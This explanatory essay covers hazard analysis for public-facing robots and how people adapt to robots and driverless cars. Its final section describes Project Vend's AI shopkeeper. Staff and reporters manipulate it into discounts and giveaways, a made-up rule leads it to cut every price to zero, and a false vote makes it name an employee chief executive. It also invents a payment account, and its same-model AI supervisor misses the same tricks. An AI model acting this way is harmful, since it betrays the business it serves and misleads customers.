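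Analysts can do the same with the conditions a task depends on. If the robot should drive on only when the path is clear, "other than" covers the case where it classifies the path as clear while the child is still sitting there.

One might expect the number of combinations to get out of hand. Guiochet reports results for three robots, each analysed by a different person in less than half a working month. These are the combined figures for task conditions and sequence diagrams:

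| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking aid for frail patients | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Mobile robot arm for workshops and factories | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Mobile assistant for factory workers | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

The work is clearly manageable, but the share of deviations that the analysts could interpret varied from 6% to 45%, although Guiochet considers the three projects about equally complex. The robots, diagrams and analysts all differed, so some of the variation may come from the analysts' judgement. Having two people analyse the same robot separately would help to show how much. The analyst who interpreted the fewest deviations also found the most hazards, so a large volume of worksheets is not good evidence of a thorough search.

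For the walking aid, Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML with an earlier workshop analysis by a safety analyst and robotics experts. The workshop group found six of the 16 hazards. They missed a collision between the robot and someone other than the patient. The HAZOP-UML analyst reached that hazard 19 times from the task conditions and sequence diagrams. The comparison shows that HAZOP-UML added hazards to the list, but not how many were still missing, because nobody checked either list against accidents in service.

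HAZOP-UML and ESHA have complementary weaknesses. HAZOP-UML's guidewords only vary an encounter that someone has already drawn, and its diagrams leave out conditions such as poor light. A developer could sensibly use ESHA first, to discover that children will be in the aisle, and then draw HAZOP-UML diagrams of how the robot's design assumes they will behave.

### What the child believes about the robot

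HAZOP-UML can show that the child may step out too late for the robot to stop, but it is less suited to explaining why. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on work by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, deals with causes more directly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her view that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part.

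STPA has four steps, which for the supermarket would go roughly as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injured child, and the hazard is that the robot gets closer to a child than its stopping distance.
2. They draw the controllers, what each one controls, and what feedback each one gets.
3. For each control action, they consider when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
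4. They work out what could lead to each unsafe action, including false beliefs.

A controller in STPA can be software, a person or an organisation. The analysts can therefore draw the child as a controller, because the child can make the robot stop by standing in front of it and gets feedback from its movements, lights and voice. Stepping out when the robot is too close to stop is an unsafe control action. The child might do this because of any of several false beliefs:

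- The robot always stops. The child has seen it stop for adults, whom it detects from further away.
- The robot has seen me. It has a friendly face on its screen, and the eyes seem to be looking at the child, but the sensors point elsewhere.
- The robot has finished moving. In fact, it has paused to work out a new route.

Each belief suggests a change to the robot. The developer could make it detect small children as early as it detects adults, remove the eyes or make them follow what the sensors detect, and have it signal clearly before it sets off again. A guideword like "late" would not have suggested any of these changes.

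The parent and the shop manager are controllers too. The manager decides where and when the robot runs, based partly on incident reports. If staff report only injuries, the manager won't hear about near misses and may send the robot past the sweets just after school. An analyst who studied only the interactions between the robot and the child would not find this hazard.

Guiochet objects that "controller" is an unclear term for a user in human-robot interaction, and that STPA does not model scenarios. The word sounds odd for a four-year-old, who may not intend to control anything. Analysts could instead say "someone whose actions change what the robot does", and the method would work just as well. A more serious problem is that analysts have to guess what the child believes. They should check their guesses by watching children with the robot and, where the children are old enough, asking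 them.

Real-world examples and practical guidance are also still hard to find, as Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) remark in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*. They applied STPA to a robot that works alongside people and to a self-driving robot.

### What is there, what the robot believes and what it does

SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, concentrates on the robot's decisions. Most of the changes in the current version (1.1, July 2026) concern verification, so the part on finding hazards is largely the same as in 2022.

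Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to begin by describing the operating domain in enough detail. In their example of a driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, a developer who lists only "people" may miss differences between children and adults that affect safety, so each group needs its own entry. Injuries differ too, since a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones.

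Too much detail also causes trouble, because the cases multiply. Suppose the analysts distinguish three sizes of child, three postures, two levels of attention, three ways of moving, and whether an adult is close by. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 kinds of child, and with four possible decisions by the robot there are 432 cases to consider. A reasonable rule is to split a category only if the difference could change what the robot should do or how badly someone could be hurt. Splitting by posture is justified because a robot may not detect a child who is lying down. The robot itself can treat everyone as a small child instead of telling children from adults, though this would slow it down.

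Next, the analysts divide the robot's journey into steps and mark the points where it must decide what to do. For each decision, they combine what is actually there, what the robot detects, and what it could do. The table below follows the York example of a robot with an object in its path, but replaces the object with a child. The last column, which is not in the York guidance, records whether the child knows, or thinks they know, that the robot will stop.

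| What is in the path | What the robot believes | What the robot does | Outcome in the York example | Added column: does the child expect it to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child | A child | Keeps going at the same speed | Collision | If so, the child may stay put; if not, the child may jump clear |
| A child | A child | Keeps going more slowly | Less severe collision | If so, the child may take the slowing as a sign that it is stopping |
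| A child | A child | Steers round | Safe | If not, the child may dodge into the robot's new path |
| A child | A child | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction | If so, the child may stay and play; if not, the child may run off in fright |
| A child | Nothing | Keeps going at the same speed | Collision | If so, the child may stay put, and the robot gives no warning |
| Nothing | Nothing | Keeps going at the same speed | Safe | If so, a child nearby may run out in front |

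The child's expectations cast doubt on both outcomes classed as safe in the York example. Steering round a cardboard box is safe because the box stays where it is, but a child may not. An empty aisle becomes unsafe if a child who is sure that the robot will stop steps into its path to test this.

The extract in the York guidance has no row for a robot that detects a child who isn't there, but Hawkins and colleagues discuss the same mistake for a driverless car. If the car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who does not exist, the vehicle behind may run into it. Similarly, a shopping trolley could run into a supermarket robot that stops for a child who isn't there.

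The robot's belief in this example is also either yes or no. If the operating domain lists children and adults separately, there may be nobody, an adult or a child in the robot's path, and the robot may believe any of the three. With four options, that gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations instead of 16. In one of the new combinations, the robot mistakes a child for a short adult and predicts that the child will promptly step aside.

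The analysts use the table to write hazardous scenarios in a fixed form that gives what the robot is doing, the relevant state of its environment, and its decision. For example, the robot is following its planned path, a child is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief out of the scenario because they regard it only as a possible cause. This makes sense because the collision is the same whatever caused the decision.

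The child's belief is less clearly part of the environment, but it affects what the child will do next. A developer could test the robot in two scenarios, one with a child who has seen it stop before and one with a child who hasn't.

### When people talk to the machine

Safety researchers have started to apply STPA to language models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) used it on a published safety argument for keeping an advanced AI system under control, and found causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines a tool that uses a language model to help engineers with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer on call. Both works concern fairly specialised settings, so a developer whose system talks to shoppers has to adapt the method.

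Suppose the supermarket robot now uses a language model, and customers can tell it what to do. Physical limits then help the developer less, because a child can run only so fast and be in only one place at a time but can say almost anything. Small changes also matter more. If a child stands a centimetre closer, the result is usually much the same, whereas "don't stop" and "don't, stop!" use the same words and mean opposite things. Testing a thousand sentences therefore gives less assurance about the next one than testing a thousand positions does.

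Some HAZOP guidewords suit speech badly, since it is hard to say what "more" of a sentence would be. Others work very well, such as "other than", which covers a robot that hears "go" when the child said "no". The guidewords about senders and receivers are especially useful in a supermarket, where dozens of people talk at once and loudspeakers play announcements. A parent may call "come here!" to the child, and the robot may come instead. In Guiochet's study of the workshop robot, the analyst did not apply these guidewords because there was only one robot and one person.

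The robot's speech also gives the child new beliefs about it. If the robot chats fluently, the child may assume it has understood "stop" and may then walk in front of it. An analyst using STPA would add this belief to the list of those that could lead to an accident.

Because the developer can't limit what people say, it is better to limit what the robot can do in response. Separate software can enforce a speed limit and a minimum distance from people, so that nothing anyone says can change them. People can then only choose among actions that are already safe.

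The robot should usually stop when anyone says "stop", but a child who keeps shouting it for fun could strand the robot in front of a fire exit. After stopping, the robot needs to be able to move slowly out of the way, even if the child is still shouting.

### Whether the list can be complete

All these methods produce lists, and nobody can show that a list of human behaviour is complete. Their developers largely accept this. Hawkins and colleagues say that scenarios cannot be described exhaustively in an environment as open as a city street, and Guiochet says that no single technique can find every hazard. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, admit that the original ESHA guidewords have no proof of completeness. They looked for a formal classification that would provide this proof, but found no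 existing scheme with all the properties they wanted.

Harper and Caleb-Solly aim to show that analysts have considered every category, even if they can't identify every instance. This is a sensible aim, but a list of categories can be complete and still too vague to help anyone design a robot. The danger often comes from a specific instance. An analyst assessing a supermarket robot could tick off "humans" without ever thinking of a child with both legs across the aisle.

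The gap affects risk figures too. If developers calculate a robot's total risk by adding up the risks from the hazards on their list, any hazard they left out makes the total too low, and measuring the others more precisely will not correct it. Harper and Caleb-Solly therefore prefer to argue that the developer has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test from British law. They concede that a developer could meet this test and still leave too much risk. Figures remain useful for comparing two designs against the same known hazard.

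Developers cannot find every hazard, but they can find more of them and sometimes estimate how many are left. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review by a suitably qualified person. Having two teams work separately is more informative. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 24 hazards are 60% of a total of 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The true number of missing hazards is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to think of is usually hard for the other, particularly if both teams lack the same experience, such as looking after small children.

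Developers can make a similar estimate by watching real encounters. Suppose observers record the main thing each child does in 500 meetings with the robot, and six kinds of behaviour appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next meeting will bring a new kind of behaviour is then about 6/500, or just over 1%. At 100 meetings a day, the developer should expect roughly one new behaviour a day. Most will be harmless, but this rate is a strong reason to keep observing before letting the robot go faster. The estimate holds only for similar shops and children, and it depends on how finely the observers categorise behaviour.

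Simulation can try thousands of positions, speeds and timings, and is good at finding awkward combinations, such as two children approaching from opposite sides and leaving the robot nowhere to go. But simulated children do only what their programmers allow, so simulation misses behaviour the programmers didn't think of. Harper and Caleb-Solly also point out that if a rare event never occurs in a simulation, the developer can't tell whether the event really is rare or the simulator is wrong.

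Members of the public can also take part in the analysis. *EHAZOP* (2024) adapts HAZOP to ethical hazards, such as a loss of dignity, and compares what a robot does with what its user expects. For the supermarket robot, a group might ask what would happen if it moved off earlier than the child expected, did the opposite of what they expected, or never answered when they spoke to it. Engineers can ask these questions too, but they have to guess what a child expects.

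In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) tried the method with five university researchers and then with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 at a school in Hatfield, England. The pupils considered a humanoid robot that would remind people to take medicine, suggest stretching exercises, and offer a video call to anyone who seemed lonely. Both groups noticed that such prompts might not suit cultures that value stillness and silence, and the pupils noticed it sooner. The workshops also turned up three hazards that a British standard on robot ethics does not list. One was that people might start to doubt their own feelings because the robot kept telling them they were lonely.

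Of the pupils who answered the relevant question, 75% thought the group would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. This is weak evidence, since at most 13 pupils answered and no comparison group looked for hazards without the guidewords. Menon and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. A four-year-old could not take part in such a workshop, so the supermarket would need to watch small children play near the robot and talk to parents and nursery staff. According to the website Stories and Computing, analysts can also apply EHAZOP to an AI system without a body, which would include a chatbot.

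The most reliable answer to the objection is to depend less on the list of what people might do. A child might do countless things near a robot, but the robot can injure the child in far fewer ways. It can hit, crush, trap, trip or fall on the child, and perhaps burn or shock them. A developer can work through these injuries using facts about the machine. Inherently safe design, which comes first in ISO's order of risk reduction, makes it much less dangerous to hug the robot, jump out at it or lie down in front of it.

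Even this design does not make every behaviour safe. A child could climb on the robot to reach a high shelf and pull the shelf down, a hazard that a list of the robot's moving parts would not reveal. Finding such hazards still takes some imagination, so the developer should do the hazard analysis as well. For some jobs, it is simpler to have the robot work when the public is absent. If customers can order the day before, the robot can take their shopping to the counter before the supermarket opens.

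## When people adapt to the system

Suppose that in the supermarket robot's first week, observers find that children step in front of it on 4 of every 100 passes, and the developer sets its speed to one at which this rate is acceptable. Three months later, the local children have learned that the robot always stops for them, and they step out on 8 of every 100 passes. The observers counted correctly, and neither the robot nor the shop has changed.

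Adaptation is a change in people's behaviour that happens because they have learned how the system behaves. Assumptions about the public can also go out of date for other reasons, such as school holidays, but developers can often learn about those from old records. Records from before a robot arrived can't show how children will behave once they know it.

People also adjust to a robot within seconds, for example by changing course when it stops. They need no earlier experience of the robot to do this, so a developer can observe it in an afternoon with people who are new to it. But a short trial will miss most of what people learn over months, which builds up and spreads from person to person.

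### A stop that makes other people stop

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) studied how people quickly adjust to robots at a large European airport, where passengers typically meet a robot once and must rely on general expectations. They recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, then picked out 40 noteworthy moments and transcribed 22 short clips.

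In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child were walking across a hall towards a robot. The robot stopped directly in their path, though it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived if it had kept going. They stopped as well, because they couldn't tell whether it was letting them pass. After a few seconds they set off round it, one group on each side, and the robot started moving again, into the new path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past.

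A robot stops for no obvious reason, the people nearby stop as well, and nobody knows who should go next. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem (unrelated to the one in computer science). Brown had earlier described the same thing with driverless cars, which seemed to be waiting for another car and then moved off just as the other car did.

Stopping can make matters worse, although designers tend to think of it as the one action that cannot. Here, the robot's stop changed where people walked, and the robot then moved without allowing for this. If it restarted because the space ahead was clear, the space was clear only because people were already walking round it.

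At an airport café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person made more room. The robot then turned away and went round the queue, so a third person had to move. At a gate, a robot got stuck among passengers leaving a plane, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away.

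The researchers chose clips that illustrated problems, so the clips cannot show how often they happen. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. But a developer who counted only collisions would have missed these encounters, in which a hurrying passenger could have fallen.

One remedy is for a robot that has stopped for people to stay still until they have passed, and to signal clearly that it is waiting. The mother would then not have had to sprint, but the robot could get stuck if passengers kept coming.

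### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a related failure in the planner, the software that chooses a robot's path. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot freezes or makes needless manoeuvres. There is usually a way through, since people walk through such crowds all the time.

Trautman and Krause found that how accurately a robot predicts each person's path has little to do with the problem, and *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) adds that even perfect predictions of each individual would not be enough. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot, 50 centimetres apart, and the robot needs 80 centimetres to pass between them. A planner that treats their paths as fixed will find no room, however accurately it predicts them. But each person may move 15 centimetres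 aside as the robot approaches, which would give it enough space.

Trautman and Krause use the term "joint collision avoidance" for the way people in a crowd make room for one another. They built a statistical model of this behaviour and tested it on recorded data from pedestrians entering and leaving a building. The model navigated about as well as the pedestrians did, or better. But recorded pedestrians cannot react to a robot, so the test is weak evidence that people would make room for one.

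The remedy also makes the robot depend on people moving 15 centimetres, and not everyone will. The developer can still design the planner on the assumption that people will move, provided a separate speed limit ensures that the robot can stop if the gap doesn't open. The safety argument then doesn't rely on cooperation, and anyone who doesn't move would delay the robot but not get hurt.

### What people learn over months

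In the Osaka shopping centre, some of the children who abused the robot learned that they could stop it by pressing its bumper switch. A bumper switch is a safeguard for when a robot touches something, which a designer would normally expect to happen rarely and by accident. The children could now use it as a stop button, which meant deliberately reaching towards a moving robot. Pressing the switch was fun because it worked. Disconnecting it would have removed the temptation to press it, but also the protection it provided.

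Adults have a more lasting reason to take advantage of a machine that stops for them, because doing so saves them time. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse how pedestrians and driverless cars interact. A shorter account of the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Driverless cars have no such driver, so Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to cross in front of them at will.

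A simple version of the game gives a rule for when to step out. Suppose a pedestrian gains g by not waiting and loses L if a car hits her, and let q be the chance that the car does not yield. If she waits, she gains nothing and loses nothing. If she steps out, her average gain is (1 − q)g − qL, which is positive when

q < g/(g + L)

Here is an example with invented numbers. The pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out, and she considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. She will step out if q, the chance that the car fails to yield, is below about one in a million. She therefore waits for human drivers if they fail to yield one time in 1,000, but steps out every time in front of driverless cars if they fail to yield one time in 5 million.

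The driverless car in this example is 5,000 times more reliable, yet she takes a risk with it that she never took with human drivers. She considers herself better off because the time she saves matters more to her than the added risk. But a safety case that assumed she would wait is now wrong.

She also has to know which cars are driverless. If she could not tell, she would have to base her decision on the average car, and with these numbers she would keep waiting until more than 99.9% of cars were driverless. People can therefore adapt much earlier if driverless cars are easy to recognise.

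The most dangerous mistake she can make is to misjudge q. Her experience comes mainly from cars that had room to stop, so she can easily learn that the car always stops without learning how much room it needs. Millard-Ball's prediction applies only where cars have that room. The car in the earlier braking example needed 15 metres to stop from 36 km/h. If she steps out 5 metres in front of it, it will probably hit her even though its software is designed to yield.

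### Evidence from driverless cars

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether people take advantage of driverless cars is mixed. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a video in which Riley Rojas, a driver in Texas, says she goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs even when it is their turn, because she knows they will stop. Her reasoning is the same as in the crossing game, but she has less to lose because she is inside a car. One driver's account cannot show how common the habit is, but her video could spread it, even to people who have never encountered a Waymo.

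In contrast, *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) concludes that pedestrians are more cautious around automated vehicles. It suggests they may be unfamiliar with how such vehicles make decisions, or unsure how the vehicles will respond. If so, they should become less cautious with experience, and a study done early in a fleet's deployment would overestimate how careful pedestrians will be later.

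Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a real driverless vehicle. For safety, the vehicle travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the power. When the vehicle was on course to meet the pedestrian, its software chose at random whether to continue at full speed or yield by travelling at half speed. The probabilities came from a version of the game of chicken in which both sides become more likely to give way as they get closer.

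The pedestrian went first in 57% of conflicts. The researchers' best-fit estimate was that a pedestrian would accept only three seconds of delay to avoid being in the same spot as the vehicle. In the simple crossing game, a person who could save one second and faced a three-second penalty would step out whenever the chance of the vehicle not yielding was below one in four. This boldness makes sense in front of such a slow vehicle, so the three-second estimate should not go into a safety case for cars at normal speeds.

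The three emergency stops in those 540 crossings are more informative, because all the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person who controlled the cut-off, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show people taking more risk because they knew they were protected.

Waymo has made its cars more assertive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Waymo's David Margines said that assertive cars are more predictable and that the company's data showed they were safer, though SFist had not seen the data. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo says that cars are disruptive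 when they are too passive, and that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, objects that the change weakens the case for driverless cars as the safer option.

Neither executive blames people who cut in front of the cars, so this is not good evidence that Waymo was responding to adaptation. But it does show how a company can make the public's knowledge out of date. A pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo surprised him by accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. He guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming. Someone who had learned to linger in front of the cars because they used to wait longer would have had no warning either.

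### Retraining on behaviour that the system has changed

When people's behaviour changes, developers often collect new data and retrain their models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when the model itself causes the changes. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

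In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, which specifies how likely each kind of case is. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), a distribution that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. A model with parameters θ* is a stable point if no other parameters give a lower average loss (a measure of prediction error) on data from D(θ*), the distribution that arises from the model's own use. Retraining a stable model on such data gives the same model again.

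Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. It has to be greater than zero.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

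A theorem guarantees, roughly, that retraining converges if people react weakly to changes in the model and the data clearly favour one set of parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Retraining might still converge in that case.

A model with one parameter shows how this works. Let θ be the number of times per 100 passes that the supermarket robot's model predicts a child will step out. The higher the prediction, the more gently the robot drives, and children find a gentle robot more fun to stop. Let μ be the rate when the model predicts zero, and suppose that each extra predicted event leads to ε extra real ones. If the developer retrains the model to match what children now do, then

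θ(next) = μ + εθ

The stable point is μ/(1 − ε). For squared-error loss, γ equals β, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. The table uses an invented μ of 4 and starts from a prediction of zero.

| ε | First four retrained predictions | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 4, 7.6, 10.8, 13.8 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 4, 8.4, 13.2, 18.6 | Nowhere; they rise until children can hardly step out more often |

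The eventual rate is the first measurement multiplied by 1/(1 − ε). The first measurement is therefore half the eventual rate when ε is 0.5 and a tenth of it when ε is 0.9. At 0.9, the developer's measurement is still far from the eventual rate after four rounds of retraining. The multiplier for children who copy each other's abuse of a robot has the same form.

Sometimes there is no stable point. Suppose the robot avoids the sweets aisle whenever its model gives at least a 50% chance that children will be playing there, and they play there only when the robot comes. If the model predicts children, the robot stays away and no children play, so the retrained model predicts none. The robot then returns, the children play there again, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of this pattern, in which the prediction alternates between one and zero for ever.

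A developer cannot treat the fact that a model has stopped changing as evidence of safety. At the stable rate of 8, the supermarket's predictions are accurate, but children step out twice as often as they would if the robot did not respond to the predictions. Retraining reduced the prediction error but not the number of children stepping out. Prediction error can also end up high. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable point is arbitrarily far from the best model, and one in which retraining leads to the worst model.

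The theory also leaves out the slow learning described above. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it, but children need time to find out what a robot does. Suppose the rate is on its way from 4 to 8 and covers half the remaining distance every four weeks. After a two-week trial it has reached only about 5.2, which a developer could easily mistake for chance. Retraining at that point would fit the model to children who are still learning. (Training a chatbot on its users' ratings can create a similar loop.)

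### Whether always yielding is safest

The argument for a car that always yields is that, in any given encounter, it is less likely to hurt the person in front of it than a car that always goes first. This argument doesn't account for how a policy of always yielding may change how often people step out and how much room they leave.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on the people who step out too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year 1,000 people step out in front of a fleet's cars with enough room for the car to stop, and 10 step out without enough. Cars that sometimes don't give way injure one in 1,000 of the first group. Any car injures one in ten of the second. A fleet of cars that sometimes don't give way therefore injures two people a year, one from each group.

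Now suppose that the cars always yield and injure only one in 50,000 of the people who leave room. Even if five times as many people step out with room, they can expect only 0.1 injuries a year between them. If the number who step out late stays at 10, the expected total falls to 1.1 injuries a year. But if that number triples, they can expect three injuries a year, and the total rises to 3.1. A developer who wants to defend always yielding therefore needs to know whether people who have learned that the car gives way also leave it less room, not just how often they step out.

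Soni and Fox are testing a different answer, in which the vehicle keeps a very small chance of not yielding so that pedestrians have a reason to give way. The threat can be a tiny risk of collision, or a larger risk of the vehicle coming uncomfortably close. A deliberate risk of collision would be hard to defend in a safety case, because its purpose is to save the vehicle time, and ISO places safety ahead of a machine's ability to do its job. Coming close is less harmful for most people, but it could make a frail person fall.

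Part of the disagreement arises because "yield" can mean either giving up a turn at a junction or braking for a person who is already in the car's path. Waymo's rolling starts make its cars less likely to give up their turn, but they are compatible with always braking for people. A developer can reasonably let a car take its turn promptly, as long as it never relies on pedestrians to get out of the way. Driving more slowly where people are likely to step out also helps, but it lengthens journeys, which the assertive cars were meant to shorten.

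People who take advantage of a system that always yields to save time will probably keep doing so, because saving ten seconds is as useful on the hundredth crossing as on the first. Supporters of always yielding can argue that early reports exaggerate the problem because novelty fades. That is much more plausible for people who interfere with robots for fun, but people in Seoul are still opening robots' lids, which is a reason to doubt it even in that case. Caution can also fade as a system becomes familiar, and people then take more risks.

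Adaptation also depends heavily on whether the same people come back. Most airport passengers have little chance to learn how a particular robot behaves, while children who live near a supermarket may meet its robot every week. Even if those children get bored with it, younger ones will keep discovering that it stops.

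## Customers who instruct chatbots and shop agents

A web form for ordering snacks lets customers enter a quantity but not a price, and the software treats the entry only as a number of packets. A chatbot that takes the same order has a single text box, in which customers can also ask for a lower price.

A customer can use the chat box to make a request ("two packets, please"), state a fact ("I work here") or try to change the rules ("staff get these free now"). Conventional shop software handles these separately, and would check a login before charging a staff price. A language model receives them all as text, together with the shop's own instructions. Developers mark which words come from the shop and train the model to give them priority, but this is learned behaviour and sometimes fails. Customers can't change the price through a conventional order form because it has no field for entering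 one.

The system therefore has to judge what kind of message it has received and whether it is true, and it often can't tell either from the wording. In an office shop run by AI agents, one employee correctly told the agents that a contract they were about to make was illegal. Another told them, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for something. An agent that disbelieved everyone would have ignored the claimed vote but also gone ahead with the illegal contract.

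### Project Vend, phase one

The shop was part of Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

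Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it then let many others use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, an item that had become popular after one employee requested one as a joke. It quoted prices for the cubes without looking up what they cost, and its steepest loss came from buying a large batch and selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it gave 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

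Staff also immediately tried to make it misbehave in more serious ways, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests such as discounts. That would explain the difference, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a polite request for 20% off looks like something a helpful assistant should grant.

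Claudius also made mistakes that had nothing to do with pressure. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

### An AI manager for the AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a browser for comparing prices and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before quoting for a new product. A separate agent handled T-shirts and other merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London and made steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

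Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial concessions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour Cash refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely, so refunds and credits had replaced some of the earlier discounts and giveaways.

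Even the fall in discounts may have had little to do with Seymour Cash, the shop's AI manager. Anthropic improved the instructions and tools during the same phase, and staff were getting tired of asking for deals. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Seymour Cash, and that the required procedures were among the changes that helped most.

A little probability shows why a supervisor can add so little. Let a be the chance that the shopkeeper accepts a bad request, and b the chance that the supervisor approves a bad request that the shopkeeper has accepted. The chance that the request gets past both is a × b. If a and b are each 10%, only one bad request in 100 succeeds. But b concerns only the requests that have already fooled the shopkeeper. If the supervisor runs on the same model, whatever fooled one will often fool the other. With b at 80%, eight bad requests in 100 succeed,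 compared with ten if there were no supervisor at all. (These figures are invented. Seymour Cash's approval rate does not give b, because some of the requests may have deserved approval.)

Anthropic acknowledges that Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect because both used the same underlying model. For example, an engineer proposed agreeing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Both agents liked the idea, and Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither mentioned the 1958 American law that bans such contracts until an employee told them about it.

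The vote was to name the AI manager later called Seymour Cash. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim, confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The project's overseers had to give the job back to Seymour Cash. A poll that allowed one vote per staff login would have prevented the false count, even with the same model.

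### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

After Anthropic's own staff slowed down, the company brought in The Wall Street Journal. Nearly 70 of the newspaper's journalists spent three weeks with Claudius from mid-November 2025, according to its account, which To Vima republished. They started with the older model and no supervisor.

Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people were in the chat. After the rest joined, one reporter worked on it for more than 140 messages until it declared a free-for-all, which was meant to last a day. An editor then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. It cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. (The newsroom returned the PlayStation.)

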